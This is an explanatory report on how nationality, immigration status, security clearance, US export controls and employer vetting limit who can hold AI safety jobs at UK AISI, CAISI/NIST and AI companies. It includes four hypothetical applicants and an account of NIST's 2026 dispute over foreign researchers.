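# Citizenship, security clearance and export-control limits on who can hold AI safety jobs

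## Safety jobs, nationality and the five checks a candidate may face

An AI safety job involves evaluating, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), aligning, monitoring or securing advanced AI systems. Citizenship, immigration status and family ties abroad can decide who gets such a job and how much of the work they may do. Five separate checks, often lumped together as "clearance", have this effect: the right to work, a nationality rule, security clearance, an export licence and the employer's own vetting. Different bodies impose them on different grounds, and a person can pass four and fail the fifth.

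### What safety staff can reach

Companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, hire their own safety staff, and so do governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a British ministry, and its recruits get access to several leading models before release, according to AISI's *Careers* page. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test companies' models, usually by agreement with the company.

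These jobs differ widely in what they give a person access to. Some researchers need only published papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access by depth. A tester with no early access waits for the public product. Black-box access means sending prompts to an unreleased model and reading its outputs, sometimes from a version that the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations and lets the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the tester see and change all of the model's internals.

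Even white-box access need not give a tester a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The company can keep them on its own servers and let the tester work through an interface or on site. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester with grey-box access could still work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. They also report that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time can hardly start vetting testers when the model arrives, so it needs people who have already passed vetting.

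Tests of weapons knowledge don't fit this ordering. Someone who checks whether a model can help build a chemical or biological weapon may do nothing more technical than type questions, yet the answers may be the most sensitive material the organization holds. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argues that such a test could release export-controlled information to whoever runs it. The article cites no ruling that confirms this interpretation of the law.

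*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to protect against the world's most capable state hackers. It would give every job at a company one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of model weights at level 5. The draft lists mechanistic interpretability, the safety research that studies a model's inner workings, among the activities that need direct access to weights. Safety work is therefore no less sensitive a category than engineering, and some of it happens where security is tightest.

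Staff also pick up unpublished know-how about training methods. RAND, an American research institute, considers this know-how harder to protect than model weights because it is spread across an organisation.

### Citizens, permanent residents, visa holders and dual nationals

A citizen is a full legal member of a state, by birth or by naturalisation (the grant of citizenship to a foreign national). A permanent resident keeps a foreign citizenship but may live in the country indefinitely. Permanent residents of the US hold a green card, and the nearest British equivalent of their status is indefinite leave to remain. A visa holder has permission to stay for a set time and purpose, and a work visa often covers one named employer. A dual national holds two citizenships.

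US export law groups people differently. It counts citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees or asylees as US persons, and everyone else as a foreign person. eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* gives the definition for ITAR, the military export code. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes *Deemed Export FAQs*, which exempt the same people under the EAR, the civilian and dual-use code. A Chinese citizen with a green card is thus a US person, while a British citizen on a work visa is a foreign person.

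The rules differ in how they treat people who have held more than one citizenship. Suppose a woman grew up as a Chinese citizen, later became Canadian, and now works in the US on a visa. The EAR treat her as Canadian because they go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that ITAR counts every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, so ITAR treats her as both Chinese and Canadian. The British civil service requires only one qualifying nationality, and her Canadian citizenship meets that requirement for most posts because Canada is in the Commonwealth.

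### The five checks

| Check | Who imposes it | What it turns on | Can the employer waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to work | The state, through immigration law | Immigration status | No, but it can often sponsor a visa |
| Nationality rule | A government, for its own posts | Citizenship, whatever a background check would show | Not on its own authority |
| Security clearance | A government, for classified material | Loyalty, character, ties and pressures; in the US, citizenship first | No |
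| Export licence | In the US, the Commerce or State Department | The technology, and the country the person counts as belonging to | No, but it can keep the person away from the technology |
| Employer's own vetting | The employer | Whatever it chooses, within employment and privacy law | Yes, unless it has promised the vetting to a government |

**The right to work** comes from immigration law, and having it does not satisfy any of the other checks. USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, has listed three separate hurdles for a non-citizen who wants a federal job: the right to work, the citizenship order described below, and a ban in the annual spending law on paying people from many countries. In Britain, once a department has confirmed a candidate's nationality, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Nationality Rules* require it to establish that the candidate can work legally in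 the UK.

**A nationality rule** applies to government posts. In the United States, *Executive Order 11935* (Ford, 1976) restricts the competitive service, the federal jobs that agencies fill by open competition, to citizens and nationals. (Nationals who are not citizens are a small group, mostly from American Samoa.) Only the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, can approve exceptions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), the parent of NIST and so of CAISI. Agencies rarely get exceptions, and only when no qualified citizen is available, according to OPM's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply*. Federal jobs outside the competitive service are more open in principle, but Congress often restricts those too through its spending laws.

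Britain's civil service admits more nationalities. Under the Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023), Commonwealth and Irish citizens, and many Europeans who settled in Britain before free movement ended, may hold any civil service post that is not reserved for UK nationals. About 75% of posts are open in this way, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guide. To hire anyone else, a department normally needs an aliens' certificate and the consent of the Minister for the Civil Service. For a single named recruit, it must show that no suitably qualified UK national is available or that the recruit has exceptional qualifications or experience. The certificate lasts five years and does not cover reserved posts.

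**Security clearance** is permission to see classified material, and candidates cannot apply for it themselves. Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, US agencies may seek clearance only for someone with a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access. The order limits eligibility to US citizens, with a narrow exception that allows limited access for foreigners with special expertise. Officials also assess each candidate's loyalty, honesty, discretion and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion", and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

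In Britain, the department responsible for a post sets its vetting level. From lowest to highest, the levels are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). All three build on the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which job adverts can present misleadingly. Every civil servant goes through BPSS, but it is "not a formal security clearance", according to the UK government's *National security vetting* (2024) guidance. The employer carries it out, checking identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record.

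**An export licence** can be necessary for work inside the US because US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and showing someone a document or explaining a method can count as one. An employer needs a licence when the technology is on the control list, no exception applies, and sending the same technology to the person's country would require one.

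The rule restricts access to technology, not hiring. BIS gives the example of a firm that wants to employ an Indian citizen who spent three years at an organisation on the Entity List, the US list of foreign bodies under special licensing restrictions. The firm may hire him if he has permission to work in the US. It needs a licence only before giving him technology that would require a licence for export to India. BIS last updated the answers containing this example before 2013, but its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) keep the same principle for deciding which country a person belongs to.

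An employer can therefore avoid needing a licence by not releasing the controlled technology. Many do this through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. The export rules also exclude published work, as well as research whose authors intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A safety researcher who does only these kinds of work does not face the export-control check.

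**The employer's own vetting** is the one check that an AI company designs itself. Thiergart and colleagues would have every employee complete a private version of the US government's background questionnaire. At the top two levels, the company would also interview the candidate and referees. Staff at level 3 would report foreign contacts, those at level 4 would give notice of travel, and custodians of model weights at level 5 would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private employer cannot investigate as a government can, and they leave open whether companies will need official help. Just Security also proposes graded checks: a simple check of status and sanctions lists for most staff, a review of foreign ties for those who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests, and the strictest scrutiny for the few who could move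 weights or switch off a model's safeguards. Both are proposals, so neither is evidence of what any company does today.

### Four applicants

Take four invented applicants with the same degree and the same publications.

Applicant A is a Chinese citizen on a US work visa. A may work for the company that sponsored the visa, and no export rule forbids the company to employ A. But A is a foreign person whose country is China, so if the job touches controlled technology, the company may need a licence or have to keep A off that part of the work. A cannot join the competitive federal service without an exception from OPM, and cannot get an ordinary security clearance. Executive Order 12968 allows foreigners limited access to classified information, but only up to the level the US government would release to their own government, which for a Chinese citizen presumably means very little.

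Applicant B is also a Chinese citizen but has US permanent residence. The two export codes go by immigration status, so the green card makes B a US person and the deemed-export rule does not apply. B can change private employers freely. However, the federal rules on competitive posts and clearances go by citizenship, so for those B is in almost the same position as A.

Applicant C is an Indian citizen who moved to London a year ago. As a Commonwealth citizen, C meets the British nationality rule for non-reserved posts if C also has the right to work, according to the Home Office. But C has not lived in the UK long enough for most vetting. AISI says that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV usually ten or more, though not all of its roles need vetting. If C instead joined an American company's London office, US export rules would normally treat C as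 Indian until C gained British permanent residence or citizenship, and as British after that.

Applicant D is a US citizen, born in China, whose parents still live there. D has the right to work, satisfies the federal nationality rule and is a US person for export purposes, so D faces none of the first three obstacles that A meets. D can also be considered for clearance, and Executive Order 12968 prohibits discrimination by national origin. However, a foreign government could put pressure on D through the parents, and potential for coercion is among the factors officials must weigh. A company could raise the same concern in its own vetting. Just Security suggests that AI companies borrow the government's criteria, including foreign influence, for the most sensitive roles. Under the SL5 draft, D would have to report foreign contacts from level 3 upwards.

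## Which nationalities government AI institutes can hire

The UK AI Security Institute recruits technical staff from almost anywhere in the world. CAISI, its American counterpart, has advertised a research post open only to US citizens. Much of the difference comes from older rules about who may hold a government job, and from how far each institute uses the exceptions to them. The sensitivity of the work cannot by itself explain the difference, because both institutes test unreleased models.

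### The UK AI Security Institute

On its careers page, AISI divides its jobs into technical and non-technical roles. For technical roles it "can hire almost all nationalities and sponsor visas". People in non-technical roles, presumably including its policy analysts and operations staff, must meet the civil service nationality rules. AISI mentions Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain and EU settled status as ways to qualify. (Settled status is the permanent right to stay that Britain gave to EU citizens who had made their home there before free movement ended.)

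The rules reflect Britain's historical ties more than its present alliances. A Nigerian or an Australian with the right to work in Britain can apply for a policy job at AISI, but an American or Japanese citizen without settled status in Britain cannot unless the department obtains the aliens' certificate described above. AISI's summary looks looser than the Cabinet Office rules, under which settlement in Britain mainly helps Europeans. A Chinese citizen with indefinite leave to remain qualifies according to AISI's summary but might not under the Cabinet Office rules.

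AISI does not explain on its careers page why the two kinds of job differ, or name the legal route by which it hires foreign researchers. The conditions for an aliens' certificate may explain the difference. A department can plausibly argue that Britain lacks a qualified candidate, or that its recruit is exceptional, when it wants someone who has trained or attacked large models. It would be much harder to argue this for a policy adviser.

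AISI uses a similar argument to pay its technical staff more. Its *Expression of Interest* advertises for researchers to work on controlling future AI agents and investigating their misbehaviour. The most senior grade earns £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". AISI says the depth of expertise the job requires justifies paying outside the government's usual framework for digital staff.

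AISI promises slightly less on nationality in the advert than on its careers page. It says there that it "may be able" to offer these jobs to people of any nationality, and it encourages applications from those who do not meet the standard rules. Neither the advert nor the careers page lists excluded countries, so a Chinese, Russian or Iranian researcher cannot tell whether "almost all nationalities" includes theirs.

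Successful candidates must also pass a criminal record check and the baseline security check (BPSS), and AISI has a "strong preference" for people who are eligible for the Counter Terrorist Check. That eligibility usually depends on some years of residence in the UK, which the next section covers. A researcher applying from abroad can therefore meet the nationality policy and still rank behind an equally good applicant who has lived in the UK for years.

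### The American rules on federal jobs

The US citizenship order dates from 1976. Until then, the Civil Service Commission, which ran federal recruitment, had barred most non-citizens under its own rule. The Supreme Court ruled against that general ban (Ford, *Letter to the Speaker of the House*, 1976), and President Ford then restricted the hiring of non-citizens by executive order.

Ford's order, which reserves the competitive service for citizens and nationals, allows exceptions for temporary appointments and for individual cases where hiring a non-citizen would help the service work better. The matching regulation, *Citizenship* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), permits appointing a non-citizen only "in rare cases", and never where a statute forbids it.

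The order does not cover the excepted service or the Senior Executive Service, which federal law also provides for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

The spending-law ban on paying certain non-citizens also applies to those services. The White House (2026) included it as Section 704 in its text for fiscal year 2027. An agency may therefore be legally able to appoint a foreign scientist but not to pay them.

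NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has an unusual exemption from the pay rule. Under *International activities*, a 1980 provision of the U.S. Code, bans on paying non-citizens do not apply to NIST's "scientific or engineering personnel". A paragraph added in 1992 lets the Secretary of Commerce hire permanent residents who intend to become citizens when a scientific or engineering field is short of suitably qualified citizens. Those appointments are exempt from the competitive-service rules and from any other statutory ban on employing non-citizens. Both exemptions remain in a later release of the U.S. Code.

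These exemptions give green-card holders a route into NIST research jobs that most agencies cannot offer. They help people on temporary visas much less. NIST may pay them, but the 1992 paragraph does not cover them, so hiring them for a competitive post would still require an exception to Ford's order.

### What CAISI requires of applicants

CAISI has not advertised the green-card route. In December 2025 it sought an AI research scientist, at a salary of $120,579 to $195,200, to evaluate AI systems in use and develop better ways to test them. The notice, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, includes the words "US Citizenship required" but does not mention a clearance. None of the duties it lists involves classified material, and the team's output includes guidelines and research papers for publication.

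NIST does not give a reason for the condition. The simplest explanation is that the post falls under the ordinary competitive-service rules and nobody sought an exception. CAISI may also want staff who could get clearance later, since it works closely with the intelligence agencies. The 1992 paragraph allows the Secretary to hire permanent residents but does not require it.

A post evaluating what models can do in cyberattacks is open to even fewer people. NIST says the job's duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence", so applicants must already hold a TS/SCI clearance. This is a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, which the government restricts to named groups of cleared people. The requirement excludes every foreigner, because ordinary clearance is open only to citizens. It also excludes most Americans, including AI security experts who have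 never worked for the government or one of its contractors.

CAISI does not require clearance for all of its national security work. NIST has also advertised a job designing security-related tests of biological AI models, such as tools that predict or design molecules. The job includes analysing the biosecurity risks of a model's abilities, but the listed conditions include drug testing and a financial disclosure, not a clearance.

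NIST recruited for both the cyber and the biology posts through direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under this procedure, it does not rate and rank applicants or give preference to veterans. The notices do not present direct hire as a way around the citizenship order. However, NIST officially regards these occupations as short of candidates, and the same facts would help it show the shortage of citizens and nationals that the 1992 paragraph requires before it can employ green-card holders.

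### Working at NIST without a federal job

Most foreign researchers at NIST do not need these exceptions because they come as associates, not US government employees. Associates include guest researchers, contractors and staff of partner organisations. NIST's *0693-0067 NAIS Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) lists about 2,800 associates and facility users. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) cites a higher figure from NIST's website of 4,140 visiting associates at its two main campuses, compared with 3,360 employees.

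A guest researcher works with NIST scientists on a shared project. A research associate comes under a cooperative agreement between NIST and an outside body, often a company or university. NIST describes arrangements in which a fellowship, grant or other outside sponsor pays a foreign guest. It also sponsors J-1 visas, which the US issues for exchange visits, and may contribute to living costs. NIST and the State Department must approve each visit. The legal basis is the same section of the U.S. Code, which allows the Secretary to support foreign nationals "not in service to the Government" while they do scientific work at NIST.

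Students and postdoctoral researchers from universities also work in NIST's laboratories through the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP). An undated PREP advert for work on AI datasets for radio networks, NIST's *Associate Research Scientist (PREP0004940)*, is marked "U.S. Citizen Preferred".

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, released on 19 December 2025, lists federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as ways to work with CAISI. A foreign evaluator could thus, in principle, work with CAISI while a university or non-profit paid their salary. They would have no right to the placement, and NIST could change the terms without any new law or executive order. This insecurity affected NIST's foreign associates in early 2026.

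### The dispute over foreign researchers in 2026

The dispute came after NIST approved a new version of its research security framework, *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, 2025), in November 2025. The update added a matrix for judging risk. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, a news outlet in Colorado, where NIST has one of its two main campuses, the matrix lists research or affiliations with universities or military bodies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria as "high risk indicators".

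The concern behind such rules predates the Trump administration's second term. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed NIST's research security and noted that countries of concern had tried to obtain information through collaborative research. NIST has described research security as a way "to enable and safeguard" joint work and says it should not be punitive.

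In January 2026 staff began to hear of much tighter limits. Congressional aides asked NIST about them on 28 January and got no answer. Several researchers told Physics Today that James Kushmerick, who directs NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the new policy at a staff meeting on 4 February.

Boulder Reporting Lab broke the story on 12 February, citing unnamed sources inside NIST. They said that foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two-year agreements, renewable for one more year, and that the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement himself. People from "high risk" countries, including China and Russia, would face review by 31 March, those from "medium risk" countries by 30 September, and those from "low risk" countries such as Britain and Canada by the end of the year. Laboratory heads would also have to show that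 no qualified American had applied.

A US science doctorate commonly takes five years or more, so a three-year cap would stop most foreign students from finishing one at NIST. One government official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs.

NIST said publicly on 17 February that the article referred to "a proposed update to decision-making criteria" and that "the update has not been finalized". It added that its programme for foreign associates was meant for short-term collaborations, but neither confirmed nor denied a three-year limit. Staff told Boulder Reporting Lab that the changes were already in effect and that some researchers had heard they must find new laboratories.

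Two Democratic members of the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February to demand that NIST stop implementing the changes until Congress could consider them (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for answers by 25 February on whether NIST had taken action against any visiting scholar and whether laboratory heads could appeal. They accepted the need to protect sensitive research, but argued that the rumoured policy went far beyond what GAO had recommended.

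A NIST employee told WIRED that the agency had already cancelled some plans to bring in foreign workers through PREP (*Major government research lab appears to be squeezing out foreign scientists*). Physics Today reported on 27 February that databases showed earlier end dates for non-citizens' agreements, and that supervisors had told some students and postdocs their access would end on 31 March. The University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Maryland together had 33 international students doing research at NIST. NIST scientists also understood that the limits would apply to green-card holders.

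One unnamed source told Boulder Reporting Lab that a separate rule barred foreign associates from entering the building at weekends, on federal holidays or after 7 p.m. unless a federal employee escorted them.

Senior managers began to back down on 24 February, when they told scientists that the decisions were not final, according to a NIST physicist. The House deadline passed the next day without a reply. On 5 March the president's nominee for NIST director, Arvind Raman, told a Senate hearing that he knew of the matter only from press reports. He promised access to "the best talent" with appropriate safeguards, but would not commit to letting current doctoral students finish their work.

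Burkhardt sent researchers their first written account on 6 March. "There is no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country," he wrote, and no mandated time limit on their stay. He also said NIST was still reviewing its security protocols. Boulder Reporting Lab, which reported the email, found that group leaders had told foreign researchers that the 31 March deadline no longer applied. NIST had stopped shortening agreements but had not restored the original end dates of those already changed, and some researchers were leaving anyway.

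NIST has never confirmed the three-year cap, the country tiers or the review dates. All three claims come from unnamed staff. Physics Today interviewed about a dozen students and scientists, nearly all anonymously. Their account of shortened agreements is the strongest evidence that managers acted on something, because it describes changes to records and not only conversations. Burkhardt's denial of an "explicit" ban or "mandated" limit doesn't rule out short agreements granted one by one.

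Neither this reporting nor the House letter mentions CAISI. The accounts come mainly from physicists at NIST's campuses in Colorado and Maryland, whereas CAISI's offices are in Washington and San Francisco. The limits concerned associates, so they would not have affected CAISI's own employees. The same approvals would presumably have applied to CAISI's guest researchers, if they sign the same kind of agreement as other NIST guests. CAISI had advertised the guest researcher route only weeks before the trouble began.

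Arvind Raman now heads both NIST and CAISI. He took office as NIST director on 30 June (MeriTalk, *Arvind Raman Begins as NIST Director*), and he also became acting director of CAISI after Chris Fall resigned three months into the job (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*, 2026).

In August the White House published a science and technology strategy that promises to attract "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security and calls for new ways to protect research. The previous year's National Security Strategy had described global talent as a threat to American workers (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). The new strategy does not by itself change Ford's order or restore anyone's agreement at NIST.

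### What the rules mean for the four applicants

The table covers nationality rules only. Each applicant would still have to pass any vetting that the job requires.

| Applicant | AISI, technical role | AISI, non-technical role | CAISI, federal research post | NIST guest researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese citizen, US work visa | Probably open, with a UK visa | Needs an aliens' certificate | Closed | Possible, with closer review |
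| B: Chinese citizen, US green card | Probably open, with a UK visa | Needs an aliens' certificate | Closed under the 2025 notice | Possible, with closer review |
| C: Indian citizen, a year in London | Open | Open, with the right to work | Closed | Possible, with review |
| D: US citizen born in China | Open, with a UK visa | Needs an aliens' certificate | Open | Not subject to the rules for foreigners |

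CAISI's advertised hiring rules are stricter than American law, and B loses most from the difference. If B intends to become a citizen and the field is short of qualified Americans, NIST could employ B without an exception from OPM, but B is ineligible under the 2025 notice. A has no comparable route. A and B might be treated alike as guest researchers, because NIST staff believed that the 2026 limits covered green-card holders like B, even though B is a US person under export law.

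Indian citizenship makes C eligible for AISI's policy and operations jobs, but American citizenship does not make D eligible. Only D can apply to CAISI. C has spent only one year in London, which counts against C where AISI prefers people eligible for the Counter Terrorist Check.

D only has to prove citizenship to meet the American nationality rule. Ford's order treats citizens by birth and by naturalisation the same, and D's parents in China don't affect whether D qualifies under it. The parents could matter for the cyber post, which is open to D only if D already has a TS/SCI clearance.

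## Security clearance: who can obtain it and which safety work needs it

A passport is enough to show that someone meets a nationality rule, but security clearance requires an investigation, after which officials decide whether to trust that person with classified material. Both British and American officials can refuse their own citizens. British officials can also clear foreigners, which American officials almost never do.

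The main British policy on clearance is the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), and the UK government's *SC* guidance pack, updated in 2024, still refers applicants to it. Officials look for signs that a person might give way to pressure, abuse their access or be careless with secrets. Debts, past convictions and a mention in MI5's files all count, though none leads automatically to refusal.

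Clearance also depends on having a job that needs it. A candidate must have a sponsor, usually the employer, and the sponsor owns the clearance, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the guidance for applicants from the government's main vetting body. The clearance normally lapses when the work ends. A safety researcher therefore cannot obtain clearance in advance to become more employable. Under British policy, departments should not expect applicants to hold clearance already unless the post is short-term and urgent. CAISI's cyber post, by contrast, is open only to people who already have clearance.

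### What each British level investigates

The clearance level depends on what the post gives access to. Each level includes the checks of the one before it. The last column gives the range of residence figures that employers and recruiters use.

| Level | Usual reason for it | Checks it adds | Years of UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Any government job | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No set figure |
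| CTC | Certain sites, public figures at risk of attack, material useful to terrorists | Security questionnaire, spent convictions, MI5 records | 2 to 3 |
| SC | Regular access to SECRET material | Credit history, sometimes foreign records | 2 to 5 |
| DV | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, long interview, referees | 5 to 10 |

Staff with BPSS alone can use information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification. *National security vetting* allows them to see SECRET material only in exceptional cases, with supervision and written authorisation.

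The phrase "material useful to terrorists" could cover the results of tests of whether a model helps someone build a weapon. But the Cabinet Office also describes CTC as "not designed to manage access to sensitive information". AISI's strong preference for CTC-eligible staff may have more to do with its office being among government buildings in Whitehall.

SC and DV also cover people who never open a classified file but could do as much damage as someone who does. This helps explain why a department might require SC for an engineer who maintains its computer systems.

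The DV interview usually lasts about three hours. It covers family, friends, foreign travel, finances, health, sexual history and general political views, though officers do not ask which party a candidate supports. Lower levels of clearance can also involve checks on relatives. Depending on the level, officials may search police and MI5 records on a candidate's partner, recent former partners, parents, partner's parents and anyone who shares the candidate's home.

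Officials can also attach conditions to a clearance. The UK government's *DV* guidance pack lists two such outcomes: clearance with restrictions, and clearance with an early review of a particular risk, usually after 18 months to two years. In principle, a department could clear a researcher with family in another country but keep them off work that concerns that country.

Employees and contractors who are refused clearance can appeal within the department and then to an independent panel chaired by a senior judge. Outside candidates have no such right of appeal, and the department need not tell them why it refused.

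### Why years in Britain count more than the passport

Vetting relies heavily on British records. The police, MI5 and credit agencies have almost no records on someone who arrived last year, so a clean result is weak evidence. The Cabinet Office therefore wants candidates to have lived in Britain long enough for "meaningful checks". Because this depends on residence rather than citizenship, it may be a problem for a British citizen who grew up in Dubai but not for an Indian citizen who has spent ten years in Leeds.

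According to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals, but officials may still need to know about a candidate's nationality and overseas connections, especially with countries that have "more challenging relationships" with Britain.

AISI's own figures for residence vary from one notice to another:

- On its careers page, UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute gives two or more years for CTC and SC, and ten or more for DV.
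- In UK AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an advert that closed in March 2026, it gives two years for SC but only "around 5 years" for DV.
- In UK AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed in July 2026, SC candidates "should normally" have lived in the UK for the past five years.

The security engineering advert refers candidates to the government's page on clearance levels, but that page gives no required length of residence. The Cabinet Office gives only a range, three to ten years depending on the level, and adds that a shorter stay is "not necessarily a bar". *5 common reasons for a security clearance refusal in the UK*, from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, gives the customary figures as three years for CTC, five for SC and ten for DV.

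These numbers differ because British policy sets no fixed minimum. The department that needs the clearance, or a vetting unit acting for it, decides whether the evidence gives enough assurance, so the figure in an advert is the employer's estimate of what will be accepted. AISI's five-year figure for SC and ten-year figure for DV match the customary ones. Its two-year figure for SC is below even the Cabinet Office's range, which suggests that its department has been willing to accept shorter histories for some posts.

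AISI has not explained why the security engineer needs longer. The department may want more evidence because the engineer would build the defences around the institute's platform, where a mistake or a betrayal could expose partners' models. Or different hiring teams may have copied different wording.

### A British employer that asks about birthplace

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is much stricter in some of its defence work. In June 2026 it advertised for a researcher to study how AI changes what cyber attackers can do. The post is in its Offensive Security Unit, part of a government initiative on AI security, and requires eligibility for DV.

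Applicants had to give their current nationality, nationality at birth, any other nationality, and country, county and town of birth in their cover letter. They also had to confirm that they had lived in Britain for ten years or explain where else they had lived and why. The institute would not consider applications without these details.

It attributes the restrictions to its partners in government. Past nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth can all restrict who may do the work, and the partners run a separate check on the successful candidate before vetting. The general description of DV mentions none of this. A researcher who naturalised as British decades ago could meet the civil service nationality rules and the ten-year residence figure and still lose the post because of where they were born.

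The Turing Institute is more flexible than AISI on residence, though. For its higher-clearance roles, it typically looks for five to ten years of continuous residence in the UK or another NATO country. An American who has never lived in Britain may therefore have a better chance at these roles than an Indian citizen who has lived there for three years.

### The American citizenship condition

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 12968 defines "employee" to include contractors, consultants and people working under government grants. An outside evaluator helping an agency with classified tests would therefore need clearance on the same terms as an official.

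The order limits ordinary clearance to citizens, which fits the test's focus on allegiance to one country. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (usually called SEAD-4), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and used by all US agencies since 2017, require candidates to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States". Even an honest and discreet foreign citizen would find it hard to meet that standard while owing allegiance to another state.

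The exception for foreigners with special expertise also requires the agency to have "compelling reasons" connected with its mission, and the access covers only named programmes, projects, contracts or grants. The person can see only what the US would release to their own government, so a British specialist in attacking AI models could plausibly qualify, but a Chinese specialist with the same skills almost certainly could not. The CAISI notices described in the previous section do not offer this route.

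A person with clearance can see particular classified information only if they need it for their work and have signed a secrecy agreement. They also consent to investigators examining their financial and foreign travel records in certain circumstances, such as unexplained wealth or a suspected leak. That consent lasts for three years after their access ends.

SEAD-4 also applies to "sensitive" government jobs whose holders never see classified information but could seriously harm national security. An agency could put a job testing unreleased AI models in this category. Applicants would then face the same questions about loyalty and foreign ties as people applying for a clearance.

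### How American officials weigh relatives abroad

SEAD-4 has thirteen guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Officials must consider the whole person, including favourable facts, but a serious concern under a single guideline can be enough for them to refuse clearance.

Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, a foreign relative counts against a candidate only if contact with that relative creates a "heightened risk" that someone could exploit, pressure or coerce the candidate. Officials consider the country involved, including whether its government is known to target Americans for secrets, and any foreign property or business interests. Failure to report a foreign contact is a separate concern.

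Candidates can answer the concern in two main ways. They can show that their relatives' country, jobs and activities make a conflict of loyalties unlikely, which is difficult for anyone whose relatives live in China, whatever those relatives do for a living. Or they can show that their ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that they would put American interests first.

Officials sometimes grant clearance to people with foreign ties. The Department of Defense (2019) granted one man eligibility despite earlier concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and his outside activities. Coacher (2022), an administrative judge in the same system, refused another applicant because of foreign influence alone. Two cases cannot show how often applicants succeed, but they do show that applicants can contest the government's concerns. Both applicants received written reasons and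 a decision from outside the office that raised the objection, which an external candidate for a British government job would not receive.

### How long clearance takes

UK Security Vetting tells applicants that it cannot give exact timescales, because several agencies carry out the checks and delays are often beyond its control. It also advises them not to resign from their current job until the sponsor confirms the clearance. In *What is security clearance?*, the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs estimates six to eight weeks for CTC or SC and up to six months or longer for DV. Applicants who have spent long periods abroad are likely to wait longer.

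Contested American cases can take years. The man who won his case in 2019 had applied in February 2017 and waited 18 months to receive the government's written concerns. In the 2022 case, the refusal came 19 months after the written concerns. Most applicants never reach that stage, so these waits are not typical.

Even six weeks is far longer than the time AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less than a week.

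### Which safety work needs clearance

Clearance protects information that a government has classified. An AI company's unreleased model is normally a trade secret rather than classified information, so an engineer can work with its weights without clearance. For the same reason, clearance isn't needed for most alignment, interpretability and red-teaming work at companies, or for research that uses only published material. If a company vets its staff, that vetting serves the purpose that clearance serves in government.

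Work that draws on intelligence needs clearance. CAISI's cyber evaluator must be able to read classified intelligence, presumably to compare what a model can do with what real attackers are doing. UK AISI's agentic risk team, which studies how people could lose control of AI agents, relies on expertise from the national security community. AISI prefers candidates for that team who are eligible for SC and may put them through DV. AISI's undated advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* requires SC for a role that involves studying trends in AI and helping to brief senior decision-makers.

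At UK AISI, people who test the hacking abilities of unreleased models may need a lower clearance than people who write briefings about AI. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* invites people to join the team that tests models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for these abilities before release. The team works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, but the standard requirement is BPSS, with a strong preference for CTC eligibility. AISI reserves the right to ask for more in particular posts.

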